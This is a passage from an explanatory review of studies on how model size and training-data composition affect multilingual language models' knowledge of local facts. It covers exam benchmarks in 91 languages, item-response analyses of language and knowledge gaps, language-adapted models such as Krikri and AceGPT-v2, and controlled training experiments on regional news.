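The researchers then trained regression models to predict these scores from 12 features. These included model size, each language's share of the pretraining data, token similarity (how much a language's tokens overlap with those of other languages) and country similarity (how much languages are spoken in the same countries). Other features described script, language family, number of speakers and digital resources.

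To rank the features, they used SHAP values, which divide each prediction among the features. Suppose the average score is 0.45 and the regression predicts 0.60 for a certain model and language (invented numbers). SHAP splits the extra 0.15 by working out how much each feature changes the prediction, averaged over all the combinations of other features to which it could be added. The features with the largest contributions overall rank highest. This is how often each feature came first:

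| Feature | Topic tests (6) | Translation tests (6) |
|---|---|---|
| Model size | 3 | 3 |
| Token similarity | 2 | 1 |
| Share of pretraining data | 1 | 2 |

Country similarity was often among the top four. Script, language family and number of speakers mattered little.

A feature's importance depends on how much it varies in the sample, so size ranking first in half of the set-ups doesn't necessarily mean that it matters more than data. Bloom's model sizes differ almost thirteenfold, while its corpus covers only 46 natural languages, so at least 158 of the 204 languages have a recorded data share of zero. Data share can't explain any differences between those languages, but token similarity can, probably because a language missing from the corpus benefits when the corpus contains similar ones. Token similarity's high rank may therefore be another effect of data composition.

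SHAP also divides credit between overlapping features. Bagheri Nezhad and colleagues point out that script may act indirectly through token similarity, so its low rank doesn't mean it is unimportant. When Longpre and colleagues measured how much training on one language helps another, pairs that shared a script did clearly better. On a scale where zero means neither help nor harm, they averaged −0.23, while pairs with different scripts averaged −0.39. *Large Reasoning Models Struggle to Transfer Parametric Knowledge Across Scripts* (2026) finds that script is still a barrier for newer models.

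Small changes to the analysis can also alter rankings like these. *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) looked at why the choice of tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, affects some languages more than others. A non-Latin script explained 17% of the variation, and data share explained 8%. After the researchers added a variable for the three languages written without spaces between words, the effect of script was no longer significant. When they left those three languages out, data share became significant.

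Feature importance can show which information helps predict scores in a particular set of models and languages, which can help researchers decide what to test next. It can't show what would happen if a developer doubled a language's share of the data and changed nothing else, because the regression data include no such change.

Bagheri Nezhad and colleagues may have missed an important feature, though they argue that their low prediction errors rule this out. Their best regression for Bloom's translations without solved examples explained only 55% of the variation, while regressions for other cases explained up to 95%.

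The models are also old (XGLM is from 2021 and Bloom from 2022), and the largest one tested has 7.5B parameters. The researchers chose them because they come in several sizes and their makers published how much of the training data was in each language, which is rarely true of newer models. Both tests use translations of the same sentences in every language, so they don't measure local knowledge.

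## Local exams in 91 languages: what larger models gain and what they still lack

*INCLUDE-2.0* (Romanou, Grandury and colleagues, 2026) tested local knowledge in much newer models than Bagheri Nezhad and colleagues used. It gave 23 models more than 220,000 exam questions in 91 languages from 86 countries. In most model families, the larger version does clearly better. But models of the same size from different families can score 20 points apart, and the Apertus models, which were trained on text in 1,811 languages, hardly improve with size.

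### Four kinds of question

The questions come from school and university exams, professional certificates and local licenses such as driving tests. About 78% were new to public test sets, which reduces the risk of contamination, although some of the exam papers may be online. Each question has four options, so chance level is 25%. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 translated every question into English and sorted them all into four kinds (the examples are invented here):

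- Region-agnostic questions have the same answer everywhere, such as the square root of 144.
- Region-conditional questions have different answers in different places, such as the speed limit in towns.
- Region-anchored questions are about one place, but English reference works cover the answer. An example is the capital of Ghana.
- Region-embedded questions are also about one place, but the answer appears mainly in local-language or specialist sources. An example is which drum people play at a certain village festival.

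Two people sorted a sample of 100 questions themselves and agreed with GPT-5.5 on about 80% of them.

Every model does worse on region-embedded questions than on region-anchored ones, by about 14 points on average. The data explanation predicts this, since people have written less about the facts in region-embedded questions. But the evidence is partly circular, because GPT-5.5 classified which facts were poorly documented. It may have picked those that were rare in its own training data, which probably overlaps with that of the other models.

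### Larger models in the same family

Romanou and colleagues analyze the effect of size only on region-agnostic questions, but comparing models of the same family in their results table shows it for all four kinds. These are some of the in-language scores, with every language counting equally:

| Model | Agnostic | Conditional | Anchored | Embedded | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37.5 | 36.9 | 38.4 | 29.5 | 34.7 |
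| Llama 3.1 70B | 56.7 | 55.1 | 65.4 | 45.3 | 54.5 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.6 | 43.9 | 50.5 | 36.1 | 45.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 65.2 | 57.2 | 68.5 | 46.9 | 59.9 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 70.9 | 66.5 | 80.0 | 57.0 | 67.3 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 60.1 | 52.5 | 61.6 | 38.8 | 54.5 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 64.3 | 54.6 | 62.7 | 43.1 | 58.6 |
| Apertus 8B | 39.7 | 36.8 | 43.6 | 32.5 | 38.0 |
| Apertus 70B | 41.4 | 39.5 | 45.1 | 32.2 | 38.5 |

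Llama 3.1 gains about 20 points between 8B and 70B parameters. After correction for guessing, its score triples from about 13% to 39%. Gemma 3 gains 15 points between 4B and 27B, Qwen 3 gains only 4 points between 8B and 32B, and Apertus gains half a point between 8B and 70B.

In the model families that benefit a lot from size, the gains are largest on well-documented facts. Llama gains 27 points on region-anchored questions and 16 on region-embedded ones, while Gemma 3 gains 18 and 11. This fits the weak claim that size matters where the corpus contains the facts. But the gains on region-embedded questions are still large, so bigger models also seem to learn more of the facts that few documents mention.

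### Different families at the same size

Model family can matter as much as model size. Qwen 3 8B beats Llama 3.1 8B by 20 points and has the same overall score as Llama 3.1 70B.

Although the two models tie overall, Qwen 3 8B leads Llama 3.1 70B by 3 points on region-agnostic questions and trails it by 4 on region-anchored and 6.5 on region-embedded ones. The small Qwen makes up for its weaker local knowledge with school subjects that are the same everywhere. Part of its strength in those subjects may come from a mode in which it reasons at length before answering, which the researchers switched on for Qwen 3 and which Llama 3.1 lacks.

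Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3 32B are a better pair to compare because both have almost 33 billion parameters and both used a reasoning mode. Gemma leads by 14 points on region-embedded questions and 17 on region-anchored ones, but by less than 7 on region-agnostic ones. Its advantage is therefore mostly in knowledge of places, and size can't explain it. More regional text in Gemma's training data might, but the two families also differ in total training text, architecture and post-training.

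Gemma 4 is also newer, but that alone doesn't explain the gap. Qwen3.5 27B is newer than Qwen 3 32B, yet its score of 43.0% on region-embedded questions is within a tenth of a point of the older model's. Gemma 4 31B, by contrast, beats Gemma 3 27B by 10 points on these questions, almost as much as Gemma 3 gained from a sixfold increase in size.

The four proprietary models score between 70.1% (GPT-5.4-mini) and 79.7% (Gemini 3.5 Flash), all higher than Gemma 4 31B. Their makers publish neither the models' size nor their training data, so their lead is weak evidence on whether size or data matters more.

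### Apertus: text in 1,811 languages

Apertus's results seem hard to reconcile with the data explanation. Two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing center led the project, which aimed to serve many languages. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) report in *Apertus* that they trained both sizes on 15 trillion tokens, about 40% of them non-English. Qwen 3's corpus covers roughly a tenth as many languages. Yet Apertus 8B trails Qwen 3 8B by more than 16 points, and Apertus 70B trails Llama 3.1 70B by 16. Several people worked on both INCLUDE-2.0 and Apertus, so they had no reason to treat Apertus unfairly.

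The result is evidence against a simple version of the data explanation, in which covering more languages is enough. It is weaker evidence against the view that the amount of text in each language matters. The Apertus team kept languages in roughly the proportions in which they occur on the web, so a few large ones take up most of the 40%. To maintain those proportions after filtering the larger languages for quality, the team sampled the web text available in languages outside the 20 with the most text. They used a random third of it in the first 12 trillion tokens of training and a random tenth in the last 3 trillion. This left out part of the text even in the languages that had the least.

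The way the test collects answers could also have lowered Apertus's scores. The models had to write the letter of their answer inside a tag. The scoring accepted several other formats, but a response without a recognizable letter counted as wrong. Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026), in *Apertus 1.5*, warn that missed or cut-off answers can make chat models look weaker than they are.

The Apertus team's own tests help to check this. They ran the base models, before chat training, on two earlier versions of the exam test and used probability scoring, as Khan and colleagues did for the Quebec idioms:

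| Test | Apertus 8B | Apertus 70B | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INCLUDE-2.0, 91 languages (written answers) | 38.0 | 38.5 | 34.7 | 54.5 |
| INCLUDE V1, 44 languages (probabilities) | 54.8 | 57.0 | 48.8 | 64.1 |
| INCLUDE V2, 45 languages (probabilities) | 37.3 | 38.5 | 37.4 | 43.7 |

Because the questions differ, only the gains from size are comparable across rows, not the scores themselves. Apertus gains 1 to 2 points with probability scoring, while Llama gains 6 to 15. The answer format may have lowered the Apertus scores in INCLUDE-2.0, but it can't be the main reason the 70B model is barely better than the 8B.

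The multilingual corpus does seem to have helped at 8B, but the advantage is gone at 70B. Apertus 8B beats Llama 3.1 8B by 6 points on the 44 languages, and Dorkin and colleagues found it almost 10 points ahead in Estonian before they trained both models further.

Something about the larger Apertus model's training, or the quality of the corpus as a whole, probably held it back, because it also gains little in English. On MMLU, the test of academic subjects, Apertus rises from 61.6% to 65.2% between the two sizes, while Llama 3.1 rises from 63.4% to 75.9%. Apertus had trillions of tokens of English, so a shortage of local text can't explain its small gain there. This makes it less likely that the 8B model had already learned most of what it could from the corpus, as the strong claim would predict.

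More training has not changed this much. Xu and colleagues trained Apertus 8B on about 4 trillion more tokens and the 70B on 2 trillion more, including images and audio. On the 44 languages, the new chat models score 56.9% and 61.6%, each about 3 points higher than the old model of the same size. Xu and colleagues describe multilingual ability as the area where Apertus does best relative to its rivals, but on this test the new 8B model is 14 points behind Qwen3.5 9B, about the same as its 13-point gap on MMLU.

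### Does size close the gap between languages?

A larger model might also help by making knowledge that it already has available in more languages. Romanou and colleagues tested this on the region-agnostic questions, where missing local knowledge shouldn't matter. They fitted a regression to the answers of open-weight models from six families, each of which answered every question in English and in the original language:

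log-odds of a correct answer = β₀ + β₁ log P + β₂c + β₃c log P

P is the number of parameters, measured relative to the average model, and c is 1 for the original language and 0 for English. The log-odds are the logarithm of the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. The full model also allows for differences between families, languages and individual questions. These are the estimates, with the range in which each value lies with 95% probability:

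| Coefficient | Meaning | Estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| β₁ | Effect of size | 0.43 | 0.14 to 0.73 |
| β₂ | Effect of using the original language | −0.37 | −0.62 to −0.14 |
| β₃ | Change in the language gap with size | 0.08 | −0.21 to 0.45 |

With natural logarithms, ten times the parameters adds 0.43 × 2.3, or about 1.0, to the log-odds, which would raise a score of 50% in English to 73%. The negative β₂ means an average-sized model does worse in the original language. A positive β₃ would mean the gap narrows as models grow, but its range includes zero, so there is no reliable evidence that it narrows.

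The range is also too wide to rule out an effect of size on the gap. Taken at face value, the estimate of 0.08 means that a tenfold increase in size would close about half the gap, but the range runs from more than doubling the gap to eliminating it.

The results table points more clearly toward a narrowing. This is how many points better each model did in English than in the original language on region-agnostic questions:

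| Family | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B, 70B) | 16.3 | 10.1 |
| Aya Expanse (8B, 32B) | 16.5 | 13.0 |
| Qwen 3 (8B, 32B) | 9.6 | 7.3 |
| Gemma 3 (4B, 27B) | 9.2 | 4.0 |
| Apertus (8B, 70B) | 9.2 | 9.2 |

The gap narrows in every family except Apertus. The regression may not have shown this partly because it also included much smaller models, down to 0.27B parameters. A model that guesses in both languages has no gap, so the gap could first grow with size and then shrink, which a straight line would fit badly.

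Language difficulty also accounts for many of the errors on local questions. Of the local questions that Llama 3.1 8B answered correctly in English, it got 57.5% wrong in the original language. The figure for region-agnostic questions was 54.2%, so most of these errors don't seem to come from anything special about local facts. For Llama 3.1 70B, the figures were 33.3% for local questions and 34.7% for region-agnostic ones. This comparison suggests that the larger Llama loses much less when the language changes, though item response modeling, a statistical method that estimates the models' abilities and the questions' difficulty together, can separate language skill from knowledge more fully.

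The four proprietary models show the opposite pattern, scoring 4 to 10 points higher on local questions in the original language than in English. They may have learned many local facts from text in the local language and recall them more easily in that language. The translations may also have lost information. About 13% of all the questions are on language and linguistics, and a question about the plural of a Polish noun makes little sense in English.

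### Questions that the models fail in both languages

Romanou and colleagues call a question knowledge-dark if the 23 models as a group score no better than chance on it, both in the original language and in English, though a few models may still get it right. Of the region-anchored and region-embedded questions, 13.6% are knowledge-dark.

These questions are concentrated in a few countries. They make up 34.2% of the 5,708 questions for Ghana, 30.0% of the 8,406 for Nigeria and 25.3% of the 2,013 for Ethiopia. Qatar, Israel and Hungary also have high shares, but fewer than 260 questions each. The Ghanaian questions are in languages such as Ga and Dagbani, which have little text online. If the facts needed to answer these questions are absent from every developer's corpus, no increase in model size would recover them, which would be the clearest support for the weak claim.

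But a question might also end up in this group because it was mistranslated. GPT-5.5 made the English versions, and nobody checked all of them. Even the best model answered only 46% of the questions correctly in the original Ga, so GPT-5.5's translations from Ga may well contain errors. If a translation is wrong, a failure in English doesn't show that the model lacks the fact.

On about half of the knowledge-dark questions in Ghana and Nigeria, the models scored significantly below the 25% or so expected from guessing. Such low scores suggest a widespread misconception, a misleading translation or a mistake in the answer key, rather than ignorance alone.

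Romanou and colleagues warn against comparing countries, because each country's questions come from different exams. Comparing knowledge-dark shares has the same weakness. Ghana's exams could cover more obscure material than Kenya's, where the share is 15.2%.

### The best model overall and the best model for a language

Gemini 3.5 Flash has the highest average, but some other model beats it in 36 of the 91 languages. Only eight of these differences are statistically significant. The other 28 include Kannada, where GPT-5.5 wins by one question out of 541.

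In some languages, a much smaller model scores highest. Gemma 3 4B leads in Oromo, which has tens of millions of speakers in Ethiopia and Kenya, with 27.0% against Gemini's 23.3%. Both scores are close to chance, so this doesn't show that the smaller model knows more. Mistral 7B has a larger lead in Tangale, a Nigerian language (34.1% against 25.3%), but that result is based on 273 questions, and with so many models tested, one is likely to score well by chance.

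In most languages, the models rank in nearly the same order as they do overall, with a median correlation of 0.95. Models that are strong overall therefore seem to be strong in most languages, whether their strength comes from size, data or training. However, the study included no models trained for a single language, like those for Basque and Japanese, so it can't show how often such models would outperform general ones.

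### Translating local names and terms

Exams test whether a model can pick the right answer, while *CULTIVAR* (Chen, Dutta Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) uses translation to test whether it can produce local names and terms. The researchers took 200 sentences from FLORES, a widely used translation test, and had GPT-5.5 replace the names and places with local ones. For example, a Hindi sentence about Stanford's medical school would name an Indian institution instead. One person then corrected the sentences for each of 27 combinations of language and place.

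Thirty-two open-weight models translated both versions into English. For each model, the researchers counted how many of the newly introduced words were missing from its translations. This overstates the errors, because a model may choose a different but valid word. A Chinese speaker also went through ten models' translations from Chinese and counted mistakes in names, idioms, numbers and units. These are the results for the Qwen3.5 family, with the Chinese errors added up over sentences set in China, Britain and the United States:

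| Qwen3.5 | Local words missing (27 combinations) | Local errors (Chinese) |
|---|---|---|
| 2B | 29.3% | 116 |
| 4B | 19.2% | 62 |
| 9B | 15.2% | 38 |
| 27B | 11.5% | 22 |
| 35B (3B active) | 11.9% | 23 |
| 122B (10B active) | 10.4% | 19 |

Errors fall steeply up to 27B parameters and then level off. The last two models use a mixture of experts. The 35B model uses about 3B parameters per token but makes far fewer local errors than the 4B model, which uses all of its parameters. Total parameters therefore seem to matter more than active ones, perhaps because they determine how many names and facts a model can store.

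Models of similar size also differ a good deal. In the Chinese check, the five models of 7B to 9B make between 38 local errors (Qwen3.5 9B) and 85 (Ministral 3 8B). Across all 27 combinations, Olmo 3 7B, a mainly English model, misses 32.1% of the local words, more than Qwen3.5 2B, which is less than a third of its size.

Training data can also inflate scores. Aya Expanse 8B and Seed-X 7B lost more than 8 points on BLEU, a measure of overlap with a reference translation, when the names changed, while most models' scores moved by less than 2.5 points. Chen and colleagues suspect these two models were overfitted to FLORES, though they found no sign that the models had memorized its exact wording.

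The Chinese sentences also show how the same models perform in the same language when only the place changes. The ten models made 277 errors of all kinds in the sentences set in China, 279 in those set in Britain and 199 in those set in the United States. Some of the extra errors for China come from personal names, which the models had to convert from Chinese characters into the Latin alphabet, but that can't explain the 80 extra errors for Britain. Model size can't explain them either, because the same models handled all three sets. The most likely cause is that the models' training text covers the United States more thoroughly, although one person counted all the errors and the British sentences may have been harder.

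## Eighty models in 13 languages: knowing the language and knowing the place

A model that does badly on questions about Greece in Greek may know little about Greece, or it may know the answers but struggle with the language. Raw exam scores mix these two causes. *The Masked Advantage* (Zhang, Fei and colleagues, 2026) tests about 80 models in 13 languages to try to separate them. It finds that the models handle English better than the local language. After correcting for this, it finds that the local language nearly always gives better access to local knowledge. The results show more about what makes a model good at a language than about how much it knows about a place.

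### General and local questions, each in two languages

For each language, the researchers used two sets of multiple-choice questions. The 2,058 general questions come from Global-MMLU, a translated version of the English academic test MMLU, and don't depend on any particular culture. The local questions come from regional exams and cover topics such as a country's history, laws or customs. Native speakers selected the ones that require local knowledge, which left from 73 questions for Japanese to 1,000 each for Chinese, Hindi and Korean.

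Every model answered both sets in English and in the local language. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 translated the local questions into English, and the researchers kept only the translations that native speakers rated as good. For open-weight models, they counted the option with the highest probability as the answer, as Khan and colleagues did with the Quebec idioms.

There were 79 models, counting base and instruction-tuned versions separately. The researchers excluded any model that scored 35% or less on any set of questions, so the results cover models that already have some command of the language and leave out the weakest ones, where a shortage of training text might matter most.

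### Comparing scores on questions of different difficulty

The local questions may be harder or easier than the general ones, which makes gaps in percentage points hard to compare. A fall in accuracy from 90% to 80% doubles the number of errors, while a fall from 50% to 40% raises it by a fifth.

Item response modeling is a standard way to deal with this. It gives each question a difficulty, b, and each model an ability, θ. The chance of a correct answer depends only on the difference between them:

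P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

A model has a 50% chance of answering a question correctly if its ability equals the question's difficulty, and a 73% chance if its ability is one unit above the difficulty. The researchers adjusted all the abilities and difficulties together until the predicted chances fitted the recorded answers as closely as possible.

For each local language, a model has four abilities, one for each question set in English and in the local language. The method assumes that a question is equally difficult in both languages, so it treats any difference between the two results as a difference in ability. Abilities are measured in log-odds, so a drop of 0.79 would lower a score of 50% to 31%, but a score of 90% only to 80%.

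### Three gaps

Zhang and colleagues then calculated three gaps for each model and language:

- Global gap = θ(general questions, local language) − θ(general questions, English)
- Local gap = θ(local questions, local language) − θ(local questions, English)
- Knowledge gap = local gap − global gap

The global gap measures how much better or worse the model handles the local language than English. The local gap includes that difference plus any advantage from asking about a place in its own language. Subtracting the global gap from the local gap is meant to leave only that advantage.

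Krikri-8B, a version of Llama 3.1 8B adapted to Greek, has a global gap of −0.44 and a local gap of +0.39. Its knowledge gap is therefore:

+0.39 − (−0.44) = +0.83

If Krikri got half of the general questions and half of the local questions right in English, it would get about 39% of the general ones and about 60% of the local ones right in Greek.

In Greek, the general-purpose models average −0.26 on the questions about Greece and −0.77 on the other set, a knowledge gap of +0.51. They do worse in Greek than in English on both sets, but by much less on the questions about Greece. This is the "masked advantage" in the title, since the −0.26 alone would make English look like simply the better language for asking them about Greece.

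### Language skill follows resources, but the knowledge gap doesn't

Across all combinations of model and language, the global gap averages −0.79 and is never positive. Even in French and Chinese, it averages −0.37 and −0.44. The local gap averages +0.48 for Chinese and +0.42 for French, but is near or below zero for most other languages. The knowledge gap is positive in 98% of the combinations.

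The researchers also grouped the languages by resource level, a rough ranking of how much language data exists for each:

| Resource level | Languages | Global gap | Local gap | Knowledge gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | Telugu, Nepali | −1.22 | −0.27 | +0.95 |
| 2 | Bengali, Greek | −0.95 | −0.26 | +0.70 |
| 3 | Hindi, Persian, Korean, Polish, Dutch | −0.76 | −0.07 | +0.68 |
| 4 | Arabic, Japanese, Chinese, French | −0.54 | +0.22 | +0.77 |

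Resource level correlates with the global gap at 0.84, as the data explanation predicts. Models handle a language better, relative to English, when more text exists in that language. The correlation between resource level and the knowledge gap is −0.30, which could easily be chance with only 13 languages.

More text in a language may still add local knowledge. If extra Nepali text improved a model's answers about Nepal equally in Nepali and English, the knowledge gap would stay the same. Training on Basque text had a similar effect, raising scores on the English version of the local questions too. Models can also learn about a place from text in other languages. *Do You Know About My Nation?* (2025) found that models often answered questions about China, India and Japan more accurately than questions about Germany or Spain, even though they did poorly in Chinese and Hindi.

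### Why the knowledge gap is nearly always positive

Part of the knowledge gap may come from translation. The general questions were translated from English into the local language, and the local questions from the local language into English. If translation makes questions slightly harder, it lowers the global gap and raises the local gap, and both changes increase the knowledge gap. Zhang, Konomi and colleagues (2026), whose *GreekMMLU* supplied the Greek questions, warn that translation can change a question's difficulty. The native speakers' checks should limit the problem for the local questions, but probably don't remove it.

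Contamination would have the same effect, because models are more likely to have seen each question in its original language, which is English for the general questions and the local language for the local ones.

A positive gap can also appear because a model knows little about a place and has few correct answers to lose. *NaijaFacts* (2026) shows this with questions about Nigeria, Britain and the United States. Switching from English to Yorùbá, a major Nigerian language, lowered the models' accuracy by 22 to 24 points on the British and American questions but only 9 on the Nigerian ones. On the log-odds scale, the Nigerian drop is about 0.3 smaller, which is a knowledge gap of +0.3 in favor of Yorùbá. Yet the models got only 11.2% of the Nigerian questions right in Yorùbá, their lowest score.

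This effect could be large. Suppose, as an invented example, that a model understands 90% of questions in English and 70% in the local language, and knows 80% of the general answers and 20% of the local ones. If each question has four options and the model guesses at random whenever it doesn't understand the question or know the answer, it scores 79% in English and 67% in the local language on general questions, and 38.5% and 35.5% on local ones. Its knowledge gap would be about +0.5, even though the local language gives it no access to extra knowledge. The effect would matter less for Greek, where most models in the GreekMMLU results score higher on the Greek-specific subjects than overall.

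Several other studies found an advantage for the local language without using this method, so some of the advantage is probably real. *Evaluating Large Language Model with Knowledge Oriented Language Specific Simple Question Answering* (2025) reports that translating questions into English usually helped on general topics, but that models did better on language-specific topics in the original language. *Disentangling Language and Culture for Evaluating Multilingual Large Language Models* (2025) also found that models answered questions about a culture better in its language than in English.

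### Where the developer is based

Comparing different models on the same questions avoids much of the translation problem, because they all face the same translations. Models built in China, the United Arab Emirates and France have larger knowledge gaps in their home languages than other models do:

| Built in | Home language | Models | Their knowledge gap | Other models' gap | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
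| China | Chinese | 6 | +1.44 | +0.74 | +0.70 |
| UAE | Arabic | 2 | +1.25 | +0.65 | +0.60 |
| France | French | 3 | +1.05 | +0.75 | +0.30 |
| Europe (EuroLLM) | French, Polish, Dutch, Greek | 2 | +0.64 | +0.64 | −0.01 |

Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that regional training deepens the advantage. That's a reasonable guess, since a Chinese developer probably uses more and better Chinese text than an American one. But origin is only a stand-in for training data, which the study didn't measure. Chinese developers may also pay more attention to Chinese exams when they tune their models, and the Chinese questions come from a public test, CMMLU. The numbers are small too, with all the French models coming from Mistral and both UAE models from one family, Jais 2.

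A model can have a small knowledge gap between languages and still have plenty of local knowledge, as EuroLLM shows. The base version of EuroLLM 9B, which was trained specifically for European languages, scores 73.7% on the Greek-specific subjects of GreekMMLU, while Llama 3.1 8B, which is almost the same size, scores 54.8%. EuroLLM may be able to use much of its knowledge about Europe in English too. *MultiLoKo* points out that a small gap could mean either that a model transfers knowledge well or that its English training text already covered the place, and nobody can tell which without seeing the training data.

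### What changes as models grow

In four model families, the local gap tends to rise with model size, steeply for Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5, gently for Gemma 3 and hardly at all for Qwen 3. The knowledge gap also rises at first, but then levels off or falls. In Qwen3.5, it peaks at around 9B parameters.

The knowledge gap is the local gap minus the global gap, so if the local gap keeps rising while the knowledge gap stays flat, the global gap must be moving toward zero. Beyond a certain size, extra parameters seem mainly to bring a model's skill in the local language closer to its skill in English. The four proprietary models have some of the smallest global gaps and usually answer local questions better in the local language, as Romanou and colleagues found across 91 languages.

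These curves don't show how much more a larger model knows, because its English answers improve too. In *Language Models' Factuality Depends on the Language of Inquiry* (2025), Llama 3 70B, the largest model tested, made the fewest factual errors. Its error rate was still higher when the question wasn't in a language associated with the fact (9.9%) than when it was (2.4%).

### Five models adapted to one language

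The study also included five models whose makers had adapted them to Greek, Polish, Persian or Arabic. The figures in brackets show how far each one is above or below the average general-purpose model in that language:

| Language | Model | Global gap | Local gap | Knowledge gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greek | Krikri-8B | −0.44 (+0.33) | +0.39 (+0.65) | +0.83 (+0.32) |
| Greek | Meltemi-7B | −0.47 (+0.30) | +0.48 (+0.74) | +0.94 (+0.44) |
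| Polish | Bielik-Minitron-7B | −0.41 (+0.25) | +0.75 (+0.64) | +1.16 (+0.40) |
| Persian | PersianMind | −0.55 (+0.34) | +0.14 (+0.18) | +0.69 (−0.16) |
| Arabic | AceGPT-v2-8B | −0.23 (+0.52) | +0.31 (+0.36) | +0.54 (−0.16) |

All five models handle their language better, relative to English, than the average general model does, but only three have a larger knowledge gap. Zhang and colleagues suggest that adaptation added local knowledge in Greek and Polish but mainly improved language skills in Persian and Arabic.

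The amount of training text might explain part of this difference. *Krikri* (Roussis, Voukoutis and colleagues, 2025) reports a training mix with 56.7 billion tokens of Greek, and *Meltemi* (Voukoutis, Roussis and colleagues, 2024) used 43.4 billion. *PersianMind* (Rostami, Salemi and Dousti, 2024) used only about 2 billion tokens of Persian and started from the older Llama 2. *MELAC* (2025), a set of Persian tests, likewise found that even models tuned for Persian were weak on distinctly Iranian tasks, and that scores rose with size within each model family.

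Some of the differences between the five models could be due to chance. The study had 185 local questions for Persian and 75 for Polish. For a model that gets about half of them right, chance could shift the local gap by roughly 0.3 to 0.4 in Persian and 0.5 to 0.6 in Polish. The Greek results are more reliable because they come from 785 questions.

A model's global gap can narrow because its English gets worse, not only because its local language improves. Meltemi gained 20 points on Greek tests over the original Mistral 7B but lost 6 on English ones. Krikri gained 11 points in Greek and almost 1 in English over Llama 3.1 8B.

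### How much the adapted models know

Meltemi has a larger knowledge gap than Krikri but knows less about Greece. These are the scores of the base models on GreekMMLU, all from questions in Greek:

| Model | All subjects | Greek-specific subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.1% | 54.8% |
| Meltemi-7B | 53.1% | 56.3% |
| Krikri-8B | 63.3% | 68.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 75.7% | 82.5% |

Greek training added 14 points to the 8B Llama's score on Greek-specific subjects, while going from 8B to 70B without that training added 28. The Basque result was the opposite, with the adapted 8B model beating the original 70B on local trivia. The results probably differ because English sources cover much of what GreekMMLU counts as Greek-specific. For example, one question is about which deities are associated with the arts. The answer, the Muses, is in any English book on mythology, while few English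 readers will have read about Basque pelota.

Local training seems to help more when a model has to write its own answers. Roussis and colleagues had GPT-4o compare each model's responses to difficult Greek prompts with those of GPT-4o mini. Krikri's chat version won 31.8% of the time, while Llama 3.1 70B won 27.4% and Llama 3.1 8B won 4.0%.

Arabic gives a clearer comparison, because the makers of AceGPT-v2 gave Llama 3 the same extra training at two sizes. Liang, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Alignment at Pre-training! Towards Native Alignment for Arabic LLMs*, where the model is called LLaMA3-Tamed, report these scores on ArabicMMLU, a test of school and professional subjects:

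| ArabicMMLU | 8B | 70B | Gain from size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 45.8% | 65.5% | +19.7 |
| AceGPT-v2 | 50.2% | 66.6% | +16.4 |
| Gain from training | +4.4 | +1.1 | |

Size made a much larger difference than the extra training. On a test of Arab culture, the training raised the score by 2.7 points at 8B and lowered it by 1.1 at 70B. But this is weak evidence about what local text can do. The 100 billion tokens also included English, Chinese, mathematics and code, and the 10 billion tokens of Arabic text used afterwards had been rewritten to make them cleaner and safer, not to add facts about the Arab world.

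Kinas, Ociepa and colleagues (2026), in *Bielik-Minitron-7B*, removed a third of the parameters from an 11B Polish model and then trained the smaller model to imitate the original. It kept 94.0% of the original's score on reading comprehension but 88.6% on INCLUDE, the test of regional knowledge. That fits the idea that facts need more parameters than language skills do, although INCLUDE covers 44 languages, not just Polish, and longer retraining might have recovered more. On a leaderboard of Polish language tasks, the 7B model still scored 62.5, slightly above Qwen2.5 32B at 61.2.

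## Training small models on chosen data: experiments that change one thing at a time

Most of the models compared so far differ in many ways besides size and training data. Even the Basque study, which trained two sizes of Llama on the same text, started from models whose original corpus Meta has not published. To isolate the effect of data composition, researchers have to train models from scratch with the same architecture, settings and number of tokens, and change only the text. Any gap in performance beyond random variation between runs then comes from the text. If they repeat the runs at another size, they can compare the effect of the text with the effect of model size.

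Such experiments are expensive, so most of the models have about 1 billion parameters or fewer. In that range, models do much worse when text is missing or scarce, and adding parameters helps little. But when there is more text, larger models gain more from it than smaller ones.

Two training runs with the same token count can still differ in how much distinct text they use, because when a region has little text, the model has to go through it several times to reach the total.

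### News from four continents

For *Metadata Conditioned Large Language Models for Localization* (2026), Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos trained 31 models on English-language news from 17 countries. Ten have 0.5B parameters and 21 have 1B. All use the Llama 3 architecture and the same settings, and each trained on 41.9 billion tokens. Each local model trained on news from one continent: Africa, America, Asia or Europe (Britain and Ireland only). The global models trained on news from all four.

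For some of the models, the researchers labeled the start of every article with its web address, country and continent. They wanted to know whether a model that learns where each text comes from handles each place better.

They measured perplexity, which is another way of expressing loss. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is, on average, as unsure about the next token as if it had to pick from eight equally likely ones, so lower is better. Each continent's test set has 1,000 articles that the researchers kept out of training. These are the results for local models with labels. The last column gives the best result by a model trained on a different continent:

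| Test news | 0.5B, same continent | 1B, same continent | 1B, best other continent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 9.53 | 9.06 | 13.49 |
| America | 9.84 | 8.35 | 14.43 |
| Asia | 8.50 | 7.53 | 11.87 |
| Europe | 9.62 | 8.55 | 13.09 |

Doubling the parameters lowers perplexity by 0.5 to 1.5 points, while training on news from the wrong continent raises it by at least 4.3 points, so a 0.5B model trained on local news beats every 1B model trained on news from elsewhere. The comparison is uneven, though, because it compares a modest change in model size with a complete replacement of the training text.

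The researchers also tested a milder change by training 1B global models with one continent left out. They kept the total at 41.9 billion tokens, so these models had more news from the other three continents. Perplexity still rose, both on news from the missing continent and on a mixed test set. The increase was similar whichever continent was missing, though leaving out America usually raised perplexity the least. Labels didn't make up for the missing news.

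The paper plots these increases on a scale from 0 to 6 points without printing the values, so we can't compare them exactly with the effect of model size. In the global models, doubling the parameters lowered perplexity by 1.4 to 1.8 points on each continent's news. Leaving out a continent probably raises perplexity by less than the 4 to 6 points in the table, because a model trained on three other continents should do better than a model trained on one.

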